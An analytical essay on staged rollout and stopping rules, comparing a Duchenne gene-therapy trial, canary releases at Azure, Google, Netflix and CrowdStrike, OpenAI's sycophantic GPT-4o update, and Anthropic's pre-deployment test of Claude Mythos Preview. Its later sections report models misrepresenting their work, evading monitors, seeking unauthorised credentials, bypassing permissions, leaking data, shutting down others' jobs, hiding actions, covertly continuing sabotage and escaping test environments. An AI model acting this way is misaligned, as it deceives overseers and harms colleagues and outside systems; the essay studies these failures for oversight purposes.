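
Investigators sometimes wait much longer when they cannot withdraw a treatment. *AAV mini-dystrophin gene therapy for Duchenne muscular dystrophy* (Butterfield, Shieh et al., 2025) describes a first-in-human trial of a gene therapy made by Pfizer, which employed several of the paper's authors. Duchenne muscular dystrophy is an inherited disease in which muscles lack dystrophin, a protein that protects them from damage. The disease weakens the muscles from early childhood and usually kills people between the ages of 20 and 40. The therapy delivers a shortened dystrophin gene in a single infusion of a modified virus.

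The trial began in January 2018 at three American sites. Nineteen boys who could still walk took part, with an average age of about eight and a half. Three received a low dose and 16 received a dose three times as high. Three older boys who could no longer walk also received the high dose.

At each dose level, investigators waited at least six weeks between the first and second patients. If no concern arose within three weeks of the second infusion, they could treat further patients at least three weeks apart. After six consecutive patients had received the high dose without a reason to pause, the minimum interval fell to one week. Under these rules, treating the 16 walking boys at the high dose would have taken at least 28 weeks. Before anyone received that dose, an outside committee reviewed the safety data and the muscle samples taken from the three low-dose patients after two months.

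Enrolment had to pause for a committee review if any of these occurred:

- a serious adverse event with a possible link to the treatment;
- similar, clinically significant problems in at least half of the patients at one dose;
- repeated abnormal results on certain liver tests;
- a diagnosis of inflammation in the muscles or heart;
- any other finding that the company's study team, an investigator or the committee thought should halt the dose increase or lead to a lower dose.

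Five patients had serious events that investigators linked to the treatment, and each event was enough to require a pause. Among the boys who could walk, one had dehydration, one a kidney injury and one a severe shortage of platelets, the cells that help blood to clot. The last two cases fitted a disorder in which clots form in small blood vessels. One boy needed dialysis and another a platelet transfusion, but all three boys who could walk recovered within 15 days. Among the older boys, one developed a related clotting disorder that damages the kidneys. Another, aged 16, died six days after his infusion because his heart could not pump enough blood. Butterfield and colleagues confirm that enrolment paused during the trial, but they do not say which events led to the pauses.

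The rule about half of the patients was harder to apply and left more room for interpretation than the rule for serious events. Of the 16 walking boys on the high dose, 13 had vomiting that investigators linked to the treatment and nine had low platelet counts. Both counts exceed half, yet the paper reports no side effects that limited the dose, presumably because reviewers did not consider most of these cases clinically significant.

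All five serious events occurred among the 19 patients on the high dose, a rate of 26%. At that rate, the first patient would have a serious event only about one time in four, and six patients in a row would have none 16% of the time. Even after waiting six weeks to observe the first patient, investigators could easily have found the boy healthy and decided to continue.

The staggering probably helped most by giving investigators time to change the treatment. They amended the protocol repeatedly, adding blood tests and clinic visits in the first weeks, requiring patients to stay near the hospital for two weeks, and making sure each site had a drug to treat the clotting disorder. They also doubled the minimum dose of steroids, which suppress the immune reaction to the virus. Butterfield and colleagues say the extra steroids reduced the risk of the clotting disorder in the walking boys treated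 later. This is plausible, but only two walking boys had developed the disorder before the change, so chance could also explain the improvement.

Good results in the younger boys gave limited reassurance about the older ones, however long the investigators waited. The older boys weighed 44 kg on average, compared with 26 kg for the walking boys given the high dose. Because the dose depended on weight, the older boys received about 1.7 times as much virus in total. Butterfield and colleagues suggest that older patients may also cope less well with the immune response. An AI company would face the same problem if its first users all did one kind of work and it then opened the model to teams doing another.

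Three other patients, who received the therapy outside this trial, developed muscle inflammation about four weeks after infusion, and in two of them it also involved the heart. With six weeks between patients, such a reaction would appear before anyone else was treated, whereas at one-week intervals five people would have received the therapy by then. Shortening the interval once six patients have been treated without a reason to pause makes sense for fast reactions, but it exposes more people to slow ones. The inflammation was also related to particular genetic mutations, so a sentinel patient without one of them would not have revealed it.

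A child aged two or three later died in a separate trial of the therapy. In response, Pfizer paused dosing in its large trial of boys aged four to seven on 7 May 2024. The following month it announced that the therapy had not improved movement significantly more than a placebo in that trial, and it ended development.

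## Gradual release of software: CrowdStrike in 2024 and GPT-4o in 2025

Software companies know more than drug developers about how often releasing to a small group first catches harm, because they release new versions this way many times a day. Engineers call this a canary release, after the birds miners took underground because gas overcame the birds first. It works well for catching faults that quickly cause crashes or errors.

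Two failures show the limits of gradual release. CrowdStrike released its July 2024 security update without first trying it on a canary group, a small set of users who receive a change before everyone else. OpenAI did use a canary group for its April 2025 update to GPT-4o, and expert testers sensed a problem, but the company released the update anyway. Both updates went to customers rather than staff, so they are only indirect evidence about internal rollout.

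### How a canary release works

Engineers put the new version on a small share of machines, or send it a small share of users' requests, and leave the rest on the old version. They compare the two groups for a set time, then either widen the release or restore the old version. Google's *Canarying Releases* explains that earlier testing is not enough because test systems never match live ones exactly and tests rarely cover every situation.

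The machines on the old version act as a control, like the placebo group in a drug trial. Without them, engineers would have to compare results before and after the change, and could mistake a normal difference between weekend and Monday results for a fault. Engineers must also record errors separately for each version. In Google's example, a faulty version fails 20% of requests but receives only 5% of the traffic, so the overall error rate is 1%, which may be hard to distinguish from ordinary noise.

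The smaller the share of requests a canary receives, the longer engineers must wait to detect a failure. Suppose the new version fails one request in 10,000 and the old version never fails. By the rule of three, the new version must handle about 30,000 requests for engineers to have a 95% chance of seeing a failure.

| Share of requests on the new version | Time to reach 30,000 requests | Average failures during a ten-minute rollback |
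|---|---|---|
| 1% | 50 minutes | 0.6 |
| 5% | 10 minutes | 3 |
| 100% | 30 seconds | 60 |

The average number of failures in those 30,000 requests is three, whatever the size of the canary. A small canary reduces the number of failures that occur while engineers respond. It is therefore most useful when each failure does little harm. Google notes that its calculations cover failed requests, not incidents such as a data leak, where a single event can do most of the damage. The same limit applies to an AI agent that breaks into another company's servers on its first day.

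The canary must also run at least as long as one unit of work takes, which may be a few seconds for a web page but much longer for encoding a video.

Large companies automate the decision to continue or stop a release. *Making Deployments Safe at Meta* (KL, Korenkov and colleagues, 2026) describes the automatic health checks that every code and configuration change to Meta's live systems must pass. Each change goes first to a few machines or a small region, and software monitors them for a set "bake time" at each stage. If a check fails, most of Meta's systems restore the old version automatically, while some pause and alert an engineer.

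### What large operators have measured

Updates to Azure, Microsoft's cloud computing service, pass through a staging environment, canary machines and a pilot group before they reach production, where they start in lightly used regions. *Gandalf* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2020) describes the system that monitors these steps and stops an update when faults rise.

Azure runs more than 300 updates a day, so Gandalf also has to work out which one caused a fault. It gives each update a score:

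score = Σ *w*ᵢ ln[(*P*ᵢ − *B* + 1) / (*B* + 1)]

*P*ᵢ is the number of faults in one of four periods after the update: an hour, 24 hours, 72 hours and the whole time since the update. *B* is the number of faults in the 72 hours before it. The weights *w*ᵢ are 8, 4, 2 and 1, and a period counts only if *P*ᵢ exceeds *B*. Suppose two faults precede an update and 20 follow it. If all 20 occur within an hour, they count in every period and the score is 15 × ln(19/3), or about 28. If they occur on the third day, they count in only two periods and the score is 5.5. Microsoft's engineers chose these weights because an update is more likely to have caused a fault that occurs soon after it. When they removed the weights, false alarms increased and Gandalf caught no more failures.

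Between January and November 2018, Gandalf caught 155 critical failures in updates to the software on the machines that run customers' programs. Its alarms were correct 92.4% of the time, which implies about 13 false alarms. None of these updates caused a major outage, and Gandalf stopped 99.2% of the suspicious ones before production. It reached a quick decision in about five minutes and a more thorough one in about three hours.

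Gandalf also monitored more than 1,200 deployments of the services that manage those machines. It raised 39 alarms, two of them false, and missed two real faults. It therefore caught 37 of the 39 real faults, or 95%, although Li and colleagues report 99.8%. The higher figure may be the share of approved deployments that had no fault.

Some faults took much longer to appear. One update to networking software caused crashes 24 to 72 hours after installation because its script did not account for one version of the hardware. Gandalf detected the problem while the update was still on the canary machines. If Microsoft had widened the release after the three-hour check, the crashes would have begun in production. Similarly, the harm in Rennes would not have appeared within a one-day wait.

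People can also overrule a correct alarm. When Gandalf stopped an update to Azure's computing service at the canary stage, the responsible team judged from past experience that the update had not caused the faults and had the block lifted. Gandalf stopped the update again in the pilot regions, which limited the damage. The team investigated, found that the update had caused the faults, and had a fix in place by the time pilot customers reported problems.

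Google has had similar trouble. Its checking service evaluates hundreds of thousands of changes a day and needs at least five minutes of data for each. Davidovič and Beyer (2018), in *Canary Analysis Service*, report that some users ignored a failed canary and released broken software. Because the service learns from past results, it may start to classify a fault as normal if a team keeps retrying a dangerous change.

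Davidovič and Beyer estimate that the service has probably prevented hundreds of serious outages, but they acknowledge that its effect is very hard to measure. Google considered ignoring some failed checks to see what damage followed, but decided that this would not give a clear answer because too many other factors affect how bad an outage becomes. Groups that did not use the service had noticeably more serious outages, though they may also have been less careful in other ways. In *Canary analysis*, Davidovich and Chamley cite an estimate from the navigation app Waze that canary releases can prevent a quarter of its incidents. Even on that favourable estimate, three-quarters of incidents are left to other safeguards.

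### Stopping rules that people will follow

Engineers ignore alarms partly because many are false. KL and colleagues think a check that often raises false alarms is worse than no check, because it trains people to ignore it. Meta reduced its false-positive rate from 12.1% to 2.7% in one year. It recorded whether each alarm had been correct, and let engineers test a proposed rule on 30 days of past data before adopting it. An AI company could likewise test a proposed stopping rule on records of how its staff used earlier models, to find out how often the rule would have halted a harmless rollout.

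Checking too often can also cause false alarms. An ordinary statistical test has a fixed false-alarm rate only if engineers run it once, but waiting until the end of a canary leaves users with a faulty version longer than necessary. In *Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing* (Lindon, Sanden and Shirikian, 2022), three Netflix employees describe how developers there ran such tests repeatedly, hoping to catch faults early.

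Their solution limits the total chance of a false alarm over all the checks. One simple way is to give check *n* a false-alarm probability of at most 6*α*/(π²*n*²), where *α* is the total allowed. The sum of 1/*n*² over all *n* is π²/6, so these limits add up to *α*. If *α* is 1%, the first check gets 0.61%, the second 0.15% and the tenth 0.006%. Later checks have stricter limits, but developers can look at the results after every new observation.

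Lindon and colleagues use a more efficient version of this method. In one canary it took about 11 seconds to detect a fault that stopped videos from playing, and in another it took about 65 seconds to detect slower starts. Netflix's older method would have taken 30 minutes or more. The new method also ends the test once any remaining difference is smaller than a limit the developer has set, so the developer decides in advance when to widen a release as well as when to stop it.

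These methods need a measurement that clearly gets worse when something is wrong. Netflix can count failed videos, but an AI company may have no reliable way to count acts of deception or sabotage. Even for ordinary faults, *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback* (2026) notes that researchers have done little formal work on canary releases of models whose input data are changing.

### The CrowdStrike outage

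CrowdStrike sells Falcon, a security program that companies install on their computers. Part of it runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, where it can observe everything the computer does. A fault there can crash the whole machine.

On Friday 19 July 2024 at 04:09 UTC, CrowdStrike sent out new rules for detecting attacks, and Windows computers that received them began to crash. The company withdrew the rules at 05:27, according to its *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024). Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimates that they affected 8.5 million devices, less than 1% of all Windows machines. Many of these devices belonged to organisations that run critical services, and the outage grounded flights and disrupted hospitals.

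CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) attributes the crash to a mismatch between the new type of rule, which had 21 fields, and the code that applied the rules, which supplied only 20 values. Earlier rules of this type had a wildcard, which matches anything, in the last field, so the program never looked up the missing value. One of the July rules required a specific match in that field, so the program tried to read a 21st value, went past the end of the list in memory and crashed Windows. The software that checked new rules had missed the problem because it assumed there would be 21 values.

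CrowdStrike had released four rules of this type in March and April without trouble, and it cited their success as one reason for its confidence in July. But none of the four had used the 21st field, so they were no evidence of what would happen when a rule did. Similarly, the fact that volunteers in Rennes tolerated lower doses was only limited evidence that 50 mg a day would be safe.

CrowdStrike already released new versions of its main software, Falcon, in stages, first to its own staff, then to early adopters and then to everyone else. Customers could also choose to stay one or two versions behind. Detection rules skipped these steps because CrowdStrike classed them as configuration data rather than code and wanted to send them out quickly as threats changed. Like Bial's drug in Rennes, the update had fewer safeguards because of how the company had classified it.

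CrowdStrike had only a weak reason to release the July rules quickly. A delay can leave customers open to a new attack, but these rules were meant to gather data on possible new techniques, and nothing in CrowdStrike's account suggests that waiting an hour would have mattered. The crash appeared quickly, so a short wait would have been enough to catch it. If CrowdStrike had first sent the rules to one in a thousand of the affected machines, about 8,500 would have crashed instead of 8.5 million.

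Withdrawing the rules protected computers that had not yet received them but did not repair those that already had them. CrowdStrike reported that about 99% of its Windows sensors were back online on 29 July, ten days later.

CrowdStrike now sends new rules to a canary group and then to successively larger "rings" of machines. It waits and collects data after each step, and can reverse the release if it finds a problem. Customers also have more control over when and where they receive new rules. In describing the rings, the company did not say how long each wait lasts or what result would trigger a reversal. Those details matter little for a fault that crashes every machine it reaches, but they could affect whether CrowdStrike catches a fault that takes longer to appear or affects fewer machines.

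### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model behind its chatbot ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI acknowledged that this could be dangerous for people's mental health.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes four kinds of check before a release. Staff ran the model on standard sets of questions, expert testers talked to it at length, safety evaluations mainly tested whether it would help with serious misuse, and a small number of users tried it in an A/B test, which compares two versions. The model generally did well on the standard tests, but none of those used to approve a release measured sycophancy.

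Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. They did not identify the problem as sycophancy, and some were more concerned about changes in tone and style, although OpenAI staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy for some time.

The A/B test measured users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which of two answers they preferred, and how they used the product. By these measures, users seemed to like the update. However, OpenAI had also added thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training signals for the new version, and believes they probably made the model more agreeable. The test therefore relied partly on the same kind of approval that had probably contributed to the fault. A larger or longer test of this kind might have made OpenAI more confident in the update without revealing the fault.

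OpenAI had to decide whether to withhold the update solely because of the testers' subjective doubts. It released the update because trial users had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision. Its safety evaluations could block a release, but it had no equivalent rule for problems with a model's general behaviour.

OpenAI began releasing the GPT-4o update on Thursday 24 April, and it reached everyone on Friday. OpenAI monitored the update over the weekend and by Sunday had seen a problem. Late that night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the problem. On Monday 28 April it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The episode lasted about five days, and for most of that time every ChatGPT user on GPT-4o had the faulty version. A slower release might have affected fewer people, but only if OpenAI had acted on early users' reports instead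 of their ratings.

OpenAI then changed its approval process so that deception, hallucination (stating false things as fact), unreliability or problems with personality can block a release. It committed to act on testers' impressions or indirect measurements even when A/B test results look good. It also said it would add tests for sycophancy and, for some updates, an early trial with users who volunteer to give feedback.

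This commitment is an improvement, but it does not specify how much doubt is enough to stop a release. OpenAI's review does not report how many earlier updates testers disliked that turned out to be harmless. If testers often have vague doubts, a rule that blocks every update they doubt would produce many false alarms, and managers would learn to overrule it. A less drastic rule could delay the release until someone had turned the testers' concern into a specific test. A delay in April 2025 would have done OpenAI little harm, because users already had a working version.

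CrowdStrike's update had no sentinel group, so nobody could notice the fault before it reached customers everywhere. Such a group would probably have been enough to prevent the outage, because a crash is unmistakable. OpenAI had both testers and trial users, but no stopping rule tied to what the testers noticed. It needed to decide beforehand what should happen if the people who knew the model best disagreed with the ratings.

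### When staff are the canary group

CrowdStrike's employees would have been a good canary group for the July rules, since the fault could crash any Windows computer with a recent version of Falcon. Employees are less suited to finding harm that depends on how people use a model. OpenAI said one of its main lessons from the GPT-4o episode was how many people now used ChatGPT for deeply personal advice. Employees who mostly use a model to write code would be unlikely to see how it responds to someone in distress.

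Anthropic had a different problem in spring 2026, when three changes made its programming tool, Claude Code, work worse. It began investigating customers' complaints in early March, but at first neither its tests nor its employees' use of the tool reproduced the problems. InfoQ (2026) reports that staff were using different builds from customers, that one fault appeared only in sessions left idle for a while, and that the tests were too narrow to detect a 3% fall in quality. Staff who use a different build are not exposed to the version customers receive, just as a sentinel participant given the placebo is not exposed to the drug.

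Anthropic said it would require more of its staff to use the exact public version, and would introduce waiting periods and gradual rollouts. Staged internal rollout can avoid mismatched builds, because the later users are also employees and the company can give them the same version.

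## Claude Mythos Preview and the 24-hour test before internal use

In February 2026, Anthropic kept Claude Mythos Preview out of its staff's everyday tools for 24 hours while a small group tested it. The company had never before delayed wide internal use in this way, so the episode is the most direct test so far of whether a short wait catches harm. The testers found some weaknesses and recommended going ahead. The most worrying behaviour appeared only afterwards, when staff were using the model for real work.

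### How the window worked

Anthropic used to let staff work with a new model as soon as it judged a snapshot, a copy of the model from some point in its training, to be ready. It based that judgement on capability and safety tests run during training. Staff could then use even early snapshots in agentic coding tools such as Claude Code, including in "auto mode", which lets the model act without a person approving each step.

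Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview explains why the company changed this. Training results suggested a large jump in ability, and Anthropic wanted some assurance that the model would not damage internal systems. It was particularly worried about a misaligned model, one that acts against its developers' intentions, working from inside the company.

For 24 hours, Anthropic blocked the first usable version from its agentic tools and limited access to a small testing group. Specialists in alignment, security and interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model) ran about a dozen quick checks in parallel. They included:

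- an automated audit, in which one AI model puts the new model through invented scenarios and another scores its behaviour, plus a version in which researchers suppressed the new model's internal signs of suspecting a test;
- tests of how well the model could evade the company's safeguards;
- checks for sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly on tests of dangerous abilities;
- measurements of how much the model could work out without writing down any reasoning;
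- a replay of a week of real requests that staff had made to coding agents, with software monitoring the responses;
- a review of the model's recent behaviour in training;
- attempts by security specialists to get the model to steal its own weights or the company's most important cryptographic keys.

The team combined the results into one recommendation, and research leadership reviewed it before lifting the block.

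Like the start of a drug trial, the 24-hour test involved a small group, a fixed wait and a review before anyone else joined. But Anthropic does not describe anything like a stopping rule, under which certain results would automatically have kept the block in place. The people who made the decision also led the research that the model would speed up, whereas European regulators ask drug companies to consider using outside experts.

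The exposure also differed. A sentinel volunteer takes the real drug, but Mythos Preview did no ordinary agentic work during the window, because the block covered the kind of tools involved in the later trouble. The window was therefore closer to a last round of laboratory tests than to a first dose.

### What the testers found

The testers found no evidence that the model had a consistent aim that Anthropic had not intended. The model refused to help steal its weights or the keys, even under pressure. In one test it told the user about malicious standing instructions instead of following them.

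The testers also found weaknesses. Mythos Preview was better than its predecessor at completing a secret side task without a monitor noticing. It could do more reasoning without writing it down, which made it more plausible that harmful planning would leave no readable trace. It sometimes misrepresented its own work, for example by reporting steps it had not carried out or submitting mathematical proofs it knew were wrong. The model's competence made these misrepresentations harder to spot in its records, though the testers could still detect them.

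The tests had just shown that Claude Mythos Preview was better at evading monitoring, which Anthropic was about to rely on to catch whatever the tests had missed. In a drug trial, a finding like that would be a reason to keep the next cohort small, but Anthropic moved next to widespread internal use.

### What appeared in wider use

Anthropic later recorded "a few dozen significant incidents" in internal use, nearly all with earlier versions of the model. Some versions searched for credentials they had not been given, or got around limits on their permissions. One posted internal technical material on a public website. When a researcher asked another to stop a single job, it shut down similar jobs belonging to everyone else, despite warnings to be careful. In rare cases, earlier versions tried to hide what they had done.

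After investigating, Anthropic was fairly confident that the model had been trying to finish the user's task by unwanted means and had no hidden goal. If so, the testers were right that the model had no coherent misaligned goals, but that finding gave little protection because the harm came from recklessness on ordinary tasks. Anthropic admits that it did not know how much risk these versions posed when it first started using them.

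Most of the published rates come from software that reads records of internal use afterward. Anthropic reports them mainly as shares of completions, where a completion is one output in response to one request.

| Behaviour | Rate in monitored internal use | Final version |
|---|---|---|
| Getting around a restriction to finish a task | Below 0.01% of completions (1 in 10,000) | Still occurs, less often |
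| Starting other agents with looser permissions than the user probably intended | Below 0.01% of completions | Not reported separately |
| Clearly dishonest behaviour | Below 0.0002% of completions (1 in 500,000) | No clear case |
| Putting confidential information on web pages that outsiders could open | Below 0.0002% of completions | Still occurs |
| Trying to manipulate an AI judge of its work | Fewer than ten cases | None found |
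| Covering up a violation | Below one in a million Claude Code transcripts | No clear case |

These figures are upper limits on what the software detected, and Anthropic did not give the number of completions with them. The monitoring found no sandbagging, overtly malicious acts or long-term deception. That result is less reassuring about well-hidden misconduct than about crude misconduct, given what the testers had found about the model's ability to escape notice.

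A model that misbehaves less often than its predecessor can still be more dangerous. In all the assessments that isolated the model's tendencies, every version of Mythos Preview that Anthropic used appeared less risky than its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.6. The extra danger came from Mythos Preview's greater ability and from the new kinds of work staff gave it. A stopping rule that compared the two models' rates of misbehaviour would have let the rollout continue, but a rule like the European one for healthy volunteers, which halts dosing after a single serious reaction, would probably have stopped it.

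Anthropic compares Claude Mythos Preview to an experienced mountain guide, who is more careful than a novice but leads clients up more dangerous climbs. In *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, an article for the Institute for Security and Technology, Verma and Tkeshelashvili (2026) object that this makes the risk look like the clients' choice. They compare the model to an aircraft engine, which passengers have to depend on. Their comparison fits internal use better, because an agent can harm people who never agreed to the risk, by damaging colleagues' work or outsiders' systems.

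### Why the window missed it

Anthropic reviewed the exercise and concluded that it had not pushed the model hard enough on long agentic tasks, the situation that worried it most. The company gives several reasons. The AI model that runs the automated audit struggles to imitate very long sessions convincingly. Many of the worst behaviours are rare, so testers need a great many records to see one. A small group cannot supply the variety of work that a whole company does. The 24-hour limit also encouraged the team to look for the most blatant failures. Anthropic also wished it had rehearsed the tests on an earlier snapshot, so that technical problems did not use up the time.

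A longer wait would help with some of these problems by allowing more tests, longer tasks and a search for subtler failures. It would do less about the lack of variety, because a small group would still be using the model for the same kind of work, even over a month. Anthropic recognises that keeping access narrow during a test conflicts with exposing the model to the range of situations in which it will later be used.

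Partner organisations reported no serious incidents during small-scale pilot use, but this was weak evidence that the model was safe. Wide use inside Anthropic produced dozens of such reports. The partners may have used the model less, and they may also have missed incidents, since Anthropic can monitor its own staff's sessions more closely than a customer's.

The replayed requests should have come closest to real use, but they dated from before staff had access to Mythos Preview, so people had presumably written them for less capable models. They could not include the harder, less supervised assignments that staff would give the new model once they learned what it could do. CrowdStrike had a similar gap in 2024, when none of its earlier rules used the field that caused the crash.

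Anthropic had noticed loosely similar behaviour during training and was somewhat concerned, but could not tell whether it would carry over to real work. A review of several hundred thousand training records found attempts to get around network restrictions in about 0.05% of episodes, and successful attempts in about 0.01%. The review tool flagged the model for expanding its own access in about 0.2%. These records come from much of the training process, so the testers may not have had all of them in February. Still, this was a clearer warning than the slight cytokine release in monkeys given TGN1412, because the model had already done a version in training of what it later did at work.

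Verma and Tkeshelashvili conclude that tests before deployment remain necessary but cannot be the main means of control. They want more emphasis on staged deployment, live monitoring, incident procedures, and repeated decisions about whether a model may continue. The evidence supports their case for monitoring, which found what the tests had missed, but it is less informative about staging because Anthropic describes no stage between the small testing group and widespread use.

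Anthropic then gave the model broad permissions. Its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) describes staff using Mythos Preview for research, model training and security, sometimes without frequent human involvement. The model could not manage access controls, but it had the opportunity to take most of the harmful actions the company was assessing, so Anthropic could not rely on limited permissions to rule out any of the risks. Anthropic rated the overall risk as very low, but higher than for earlier models.

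An intermediate stage might have given a few dozen people the agentic tools for real projects, with narrow permissions and close monitoring. The worst behaviour was so rare that the group would have needed time to encounter it, although agents produce completions quickly. Any early incident would have reached fewer systems.

Anthropic changed the model's training at several points in response to the incidents, and added protections after finding that the model had shared confidential information. It also urged its partners not to use the model where a reckless action would be hard to reverse. The weeks of internal use thus served as a sentinel stage for outside customers, with the early harm falling on Anthropic's own staff and systems. The early patients in the Duchenne gene therapy trial similarly gave investigators time to improve the treatment for later ones.

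Each time a model is retrained, the new snapshot may behave differently from the one that passed the test. Anthropic describes a single test window, for the first usable version. Later versions of Claude Mythos Preview were better behaved, but a company cannot count on that, so a staging rule needs to specify which changes to a model require a new wait.

### Signs that the model suspected a test

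A model may also behave differently when it suspects it is being tested. Anthropic's researchers examined Mythos Preview's internal activity during their main set of behavioural tests. In about 29% of the records, they found evidence that the model had considered whether it was being tested without mentioning it. They had not applied this new method to earlier models, so the figure does not show whether the problem was growing.

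Anthropic considers 29% low enough that, together with its other evidence, the company has a reasonably comprehensive understanding of how the model behaves in unusual situations. Verma and Tkeshelashvili are less comfortable with the figure. They point out that it is an average across all the tests, and that suspicion was more common in the scenarios most relevant to losing control of a model, such as those about resisting shutdown or working with a high degree of autonomy.

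A model's suspicion that it is being tested matters only if it changes the model's behaviour. In June, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5 reported that reducing that model's awareness of being tested did not dramatically change its behaviour. This is some evidence against the idea that the model behaved much worse than its good test results suggested, at least in the kinds of situation Anthropic tested. The February window probably missed the incidents for simpler reasons, namely their rarity and the length of the tasks.

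Britain's AI Security Institute found that Mythos Preview did not sabotage research spontaneously. But when testers gave it a record in which sabotage was already under way, it continued the sabotage at about twice the rate of earlier models, and Verma and Tkeshelashvili note that it usually did so covertly. Most short tests begin with a clean record. In a long assignment, the model builds on earlier work, including any shortcuts, so real projects may reveal conduct that does not appear in tests with a clean record.

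### The date of the internal release

Anthropic made Mythos Preview available to staff on 24 February 2026. When the date became public in April, online commenters noticed that Anthropic had apparently published two documents the same day. One was a new version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the voluntary rules it follows to manage catastrophic risks. The other was its *Risk Report* (2026), which assesses the dangers of its models. The most capable model in that report was Opus 4.6.

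Under the new policy, a risk report must cover an internal model if Anthropic determines that it could pose significant risks beyond those of its public models. One commenter thought it quite clear that Mythos Preview did, but acknowledged that this might not have been clear when internal use began. Some wondered whether Anthropic had chosen the date to keep the model out of the report. Another commenter replied that a company trying to do that would have waited until the next day, since releasing both on the same day leaves it unclear which came first.

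The shared date is weak evidence of intent. The omission itself is harder to defend, because Anthropic was already worried enough about this model to introduce a new test before letting staff use it. Anyone who read the report that week would have learned about the risks of Opus 4.6 while Anthropic's staff were starting to use a much more capable model.

### What Anthropic did with later models

Anthropic considered the 24-hour window worthwhile and said it would repeat the step for future models, with rehearsals and more tests inside its real agentic tools. Three later system cards have no section on testing before internal use: the June card for Mythos 5 and its public version, Fable 5; the July *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5; and the September *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. Anthropic may have run the test each time without reporting it, but outsiders cannot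 tell whether it did, or whether a longer or better window caught more problems.

All three cards report on monitored internal use. In June, Anthropic found Mythos 5 getting around restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of completions, about as often as Mythos Preview. Staff feedback on earlier versions included more complaints that the model had violated explicit instructions. In one case, several agents mistakenly sharing a workspace shut down one another's processes and tried to protect their own. The July and September cards also put the rate of getting around restrictions below 0.01%. Because this upper limit is the same for each model, it doesn't show whether the behaviour is becoming more or less common.

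Anthropic also had Mythos Preview review a draft of the June assessment against the company's internal discussions. Its review called the draft fair, but noted that it described the released version of the model and not every problem Anthropic had found and fixed during development. Such an assessment could easily omit harm from the first days of internal use.

The question is more pressing for models that are never released. The blog post *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026) discusses the company's August assessment, which covers events up to 15 July and discloses Model 2, an internal-only system somewhat more capable than Mythos 5. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Model 2 had not been through the full set of tests that Anthropic runs before a release. If a company runs its most thorough tests only before public release,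 an internal-only model may never undergo them, however much staff rely on it.

thezvi considers pilot use inside the company valuable if Anthropic monitors it properly, but doubts that it always does. In one set of tests, models had unintended access to the open internet 141,006 times, and in three incidents they hacked real websites. Anthropic discovered this only in a retrospective review, after the events at OpenAI. These were tests and not ordinary staff use, but they show that records can contain serious incidents for some time before anyone notices. An observation period protects people only if someone examines the records before it ends.

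Anthropic has since raised its assessment of catastrophic risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after those disclosures. It also says it has introduced more thorough monitoring and made its test environments more secure. It is setting up a regular process for publishing what it learns about its models' behaviour, in addition to the system cards, with criteria for what to report and when. If those criteria cover checks before internal use, outsiders will be able to see whether the company kept its promise to repeat the February test, and whether longer waits, such as the 14 days it announced in November for capabilities research, reveal problems that the 24-hour test missed.

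## The pauses and waiting periods of 2026

In the second half of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic paused training, held back new models and set limits on how soon they would use them. These measures are the AI industry's nearest counterparts to the stopping rules and observation periods of drug trials. The companies decided on most of the pauses only after something had gone wrong. Anthropic's waiting period, announced on 30 November, was set in advance for future models, but its main purpose is to slow AI development rather than to reveal harm.

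### The summer incidents

In July, OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face's systems while OpenAI was testing their hacking ability. The breach surprised OpenAI officials, according to Reuters' *OpenAI slows model training to bolster security after Hugging Face hack* (2026). Two incidents at Anthropic became public later that month. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* that in one of them, Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions during a cybersecurity test by Britain's AI Security Institute. Models from Google, Meta and other companies also escaped from test environments, according to CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026).

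Anthropic said that Mythos 5 kept believing it was in a simulation even after seeing evidence that it was on the live internet, and that it was willing to cause harm to complete its task. Redwood Research, a safety group that OpenAI brought in, concluded that OpenAI's agents were trying to get a high score and had no long-term plan. Anthropic had given a similar explanation for Mythos Preview's misbehaviour.

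The Hugging Face breach and the Mythos 5 incident both happened during tests. Unlike a drug developer's animal studies, a test of an AI agent can harm the public if the agent finds a way onto the internet. A staged rollout that starts when the first employee gets access would start too late to prevent such harm, so a company's access limits and stopping rules also need to cover testing.

### Pauses decided after the event

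On 18 August, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns by trial and error to earn a reward, for its latest models while it tightened and tested its research environments. OpenAI also moved resources to safety work, as Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*. It kept its largest planned run on hold while smaller ones continued, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI pauses major AI training run over cyber risks*. Around the start of September, Anthropic disclosed that it had also paused training of unreleased models for several weeks. Both companies identified reinforcement learning as one source of the trouble, because a model can learn to earn the reward by cheating or causing harm.

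Nolan presents both pauses as reactions to the incidents and mentions no earlier rule that required them. A drug trial with a rule to halt after one serious reaction would also have stopped, so the lack of a rule may have made little difference this time. But nobody outside the companies could have known beforehand that they would pause, or how bad an incident had to be for them to do so. Both companies were reportedly preparing to sell shares to the public. Without a written rule, a company might not pause after the next incident if pausing would cost it more.

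Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded the nonprofit Guidelight AI Standards, made a similar criticism to Nolan. Adler called the pauses a good first step but wanted "predictable, verifiable pacing" across the industry instead of ad hoc decisions. He also said serious preventive controls still seemed to be missing.

OpenAI did base one part of its slowdown on its existing safety framework. Tests had indicated that Astra, then an upcoming model, might have hacking ability at the level the framework defined as "critical".

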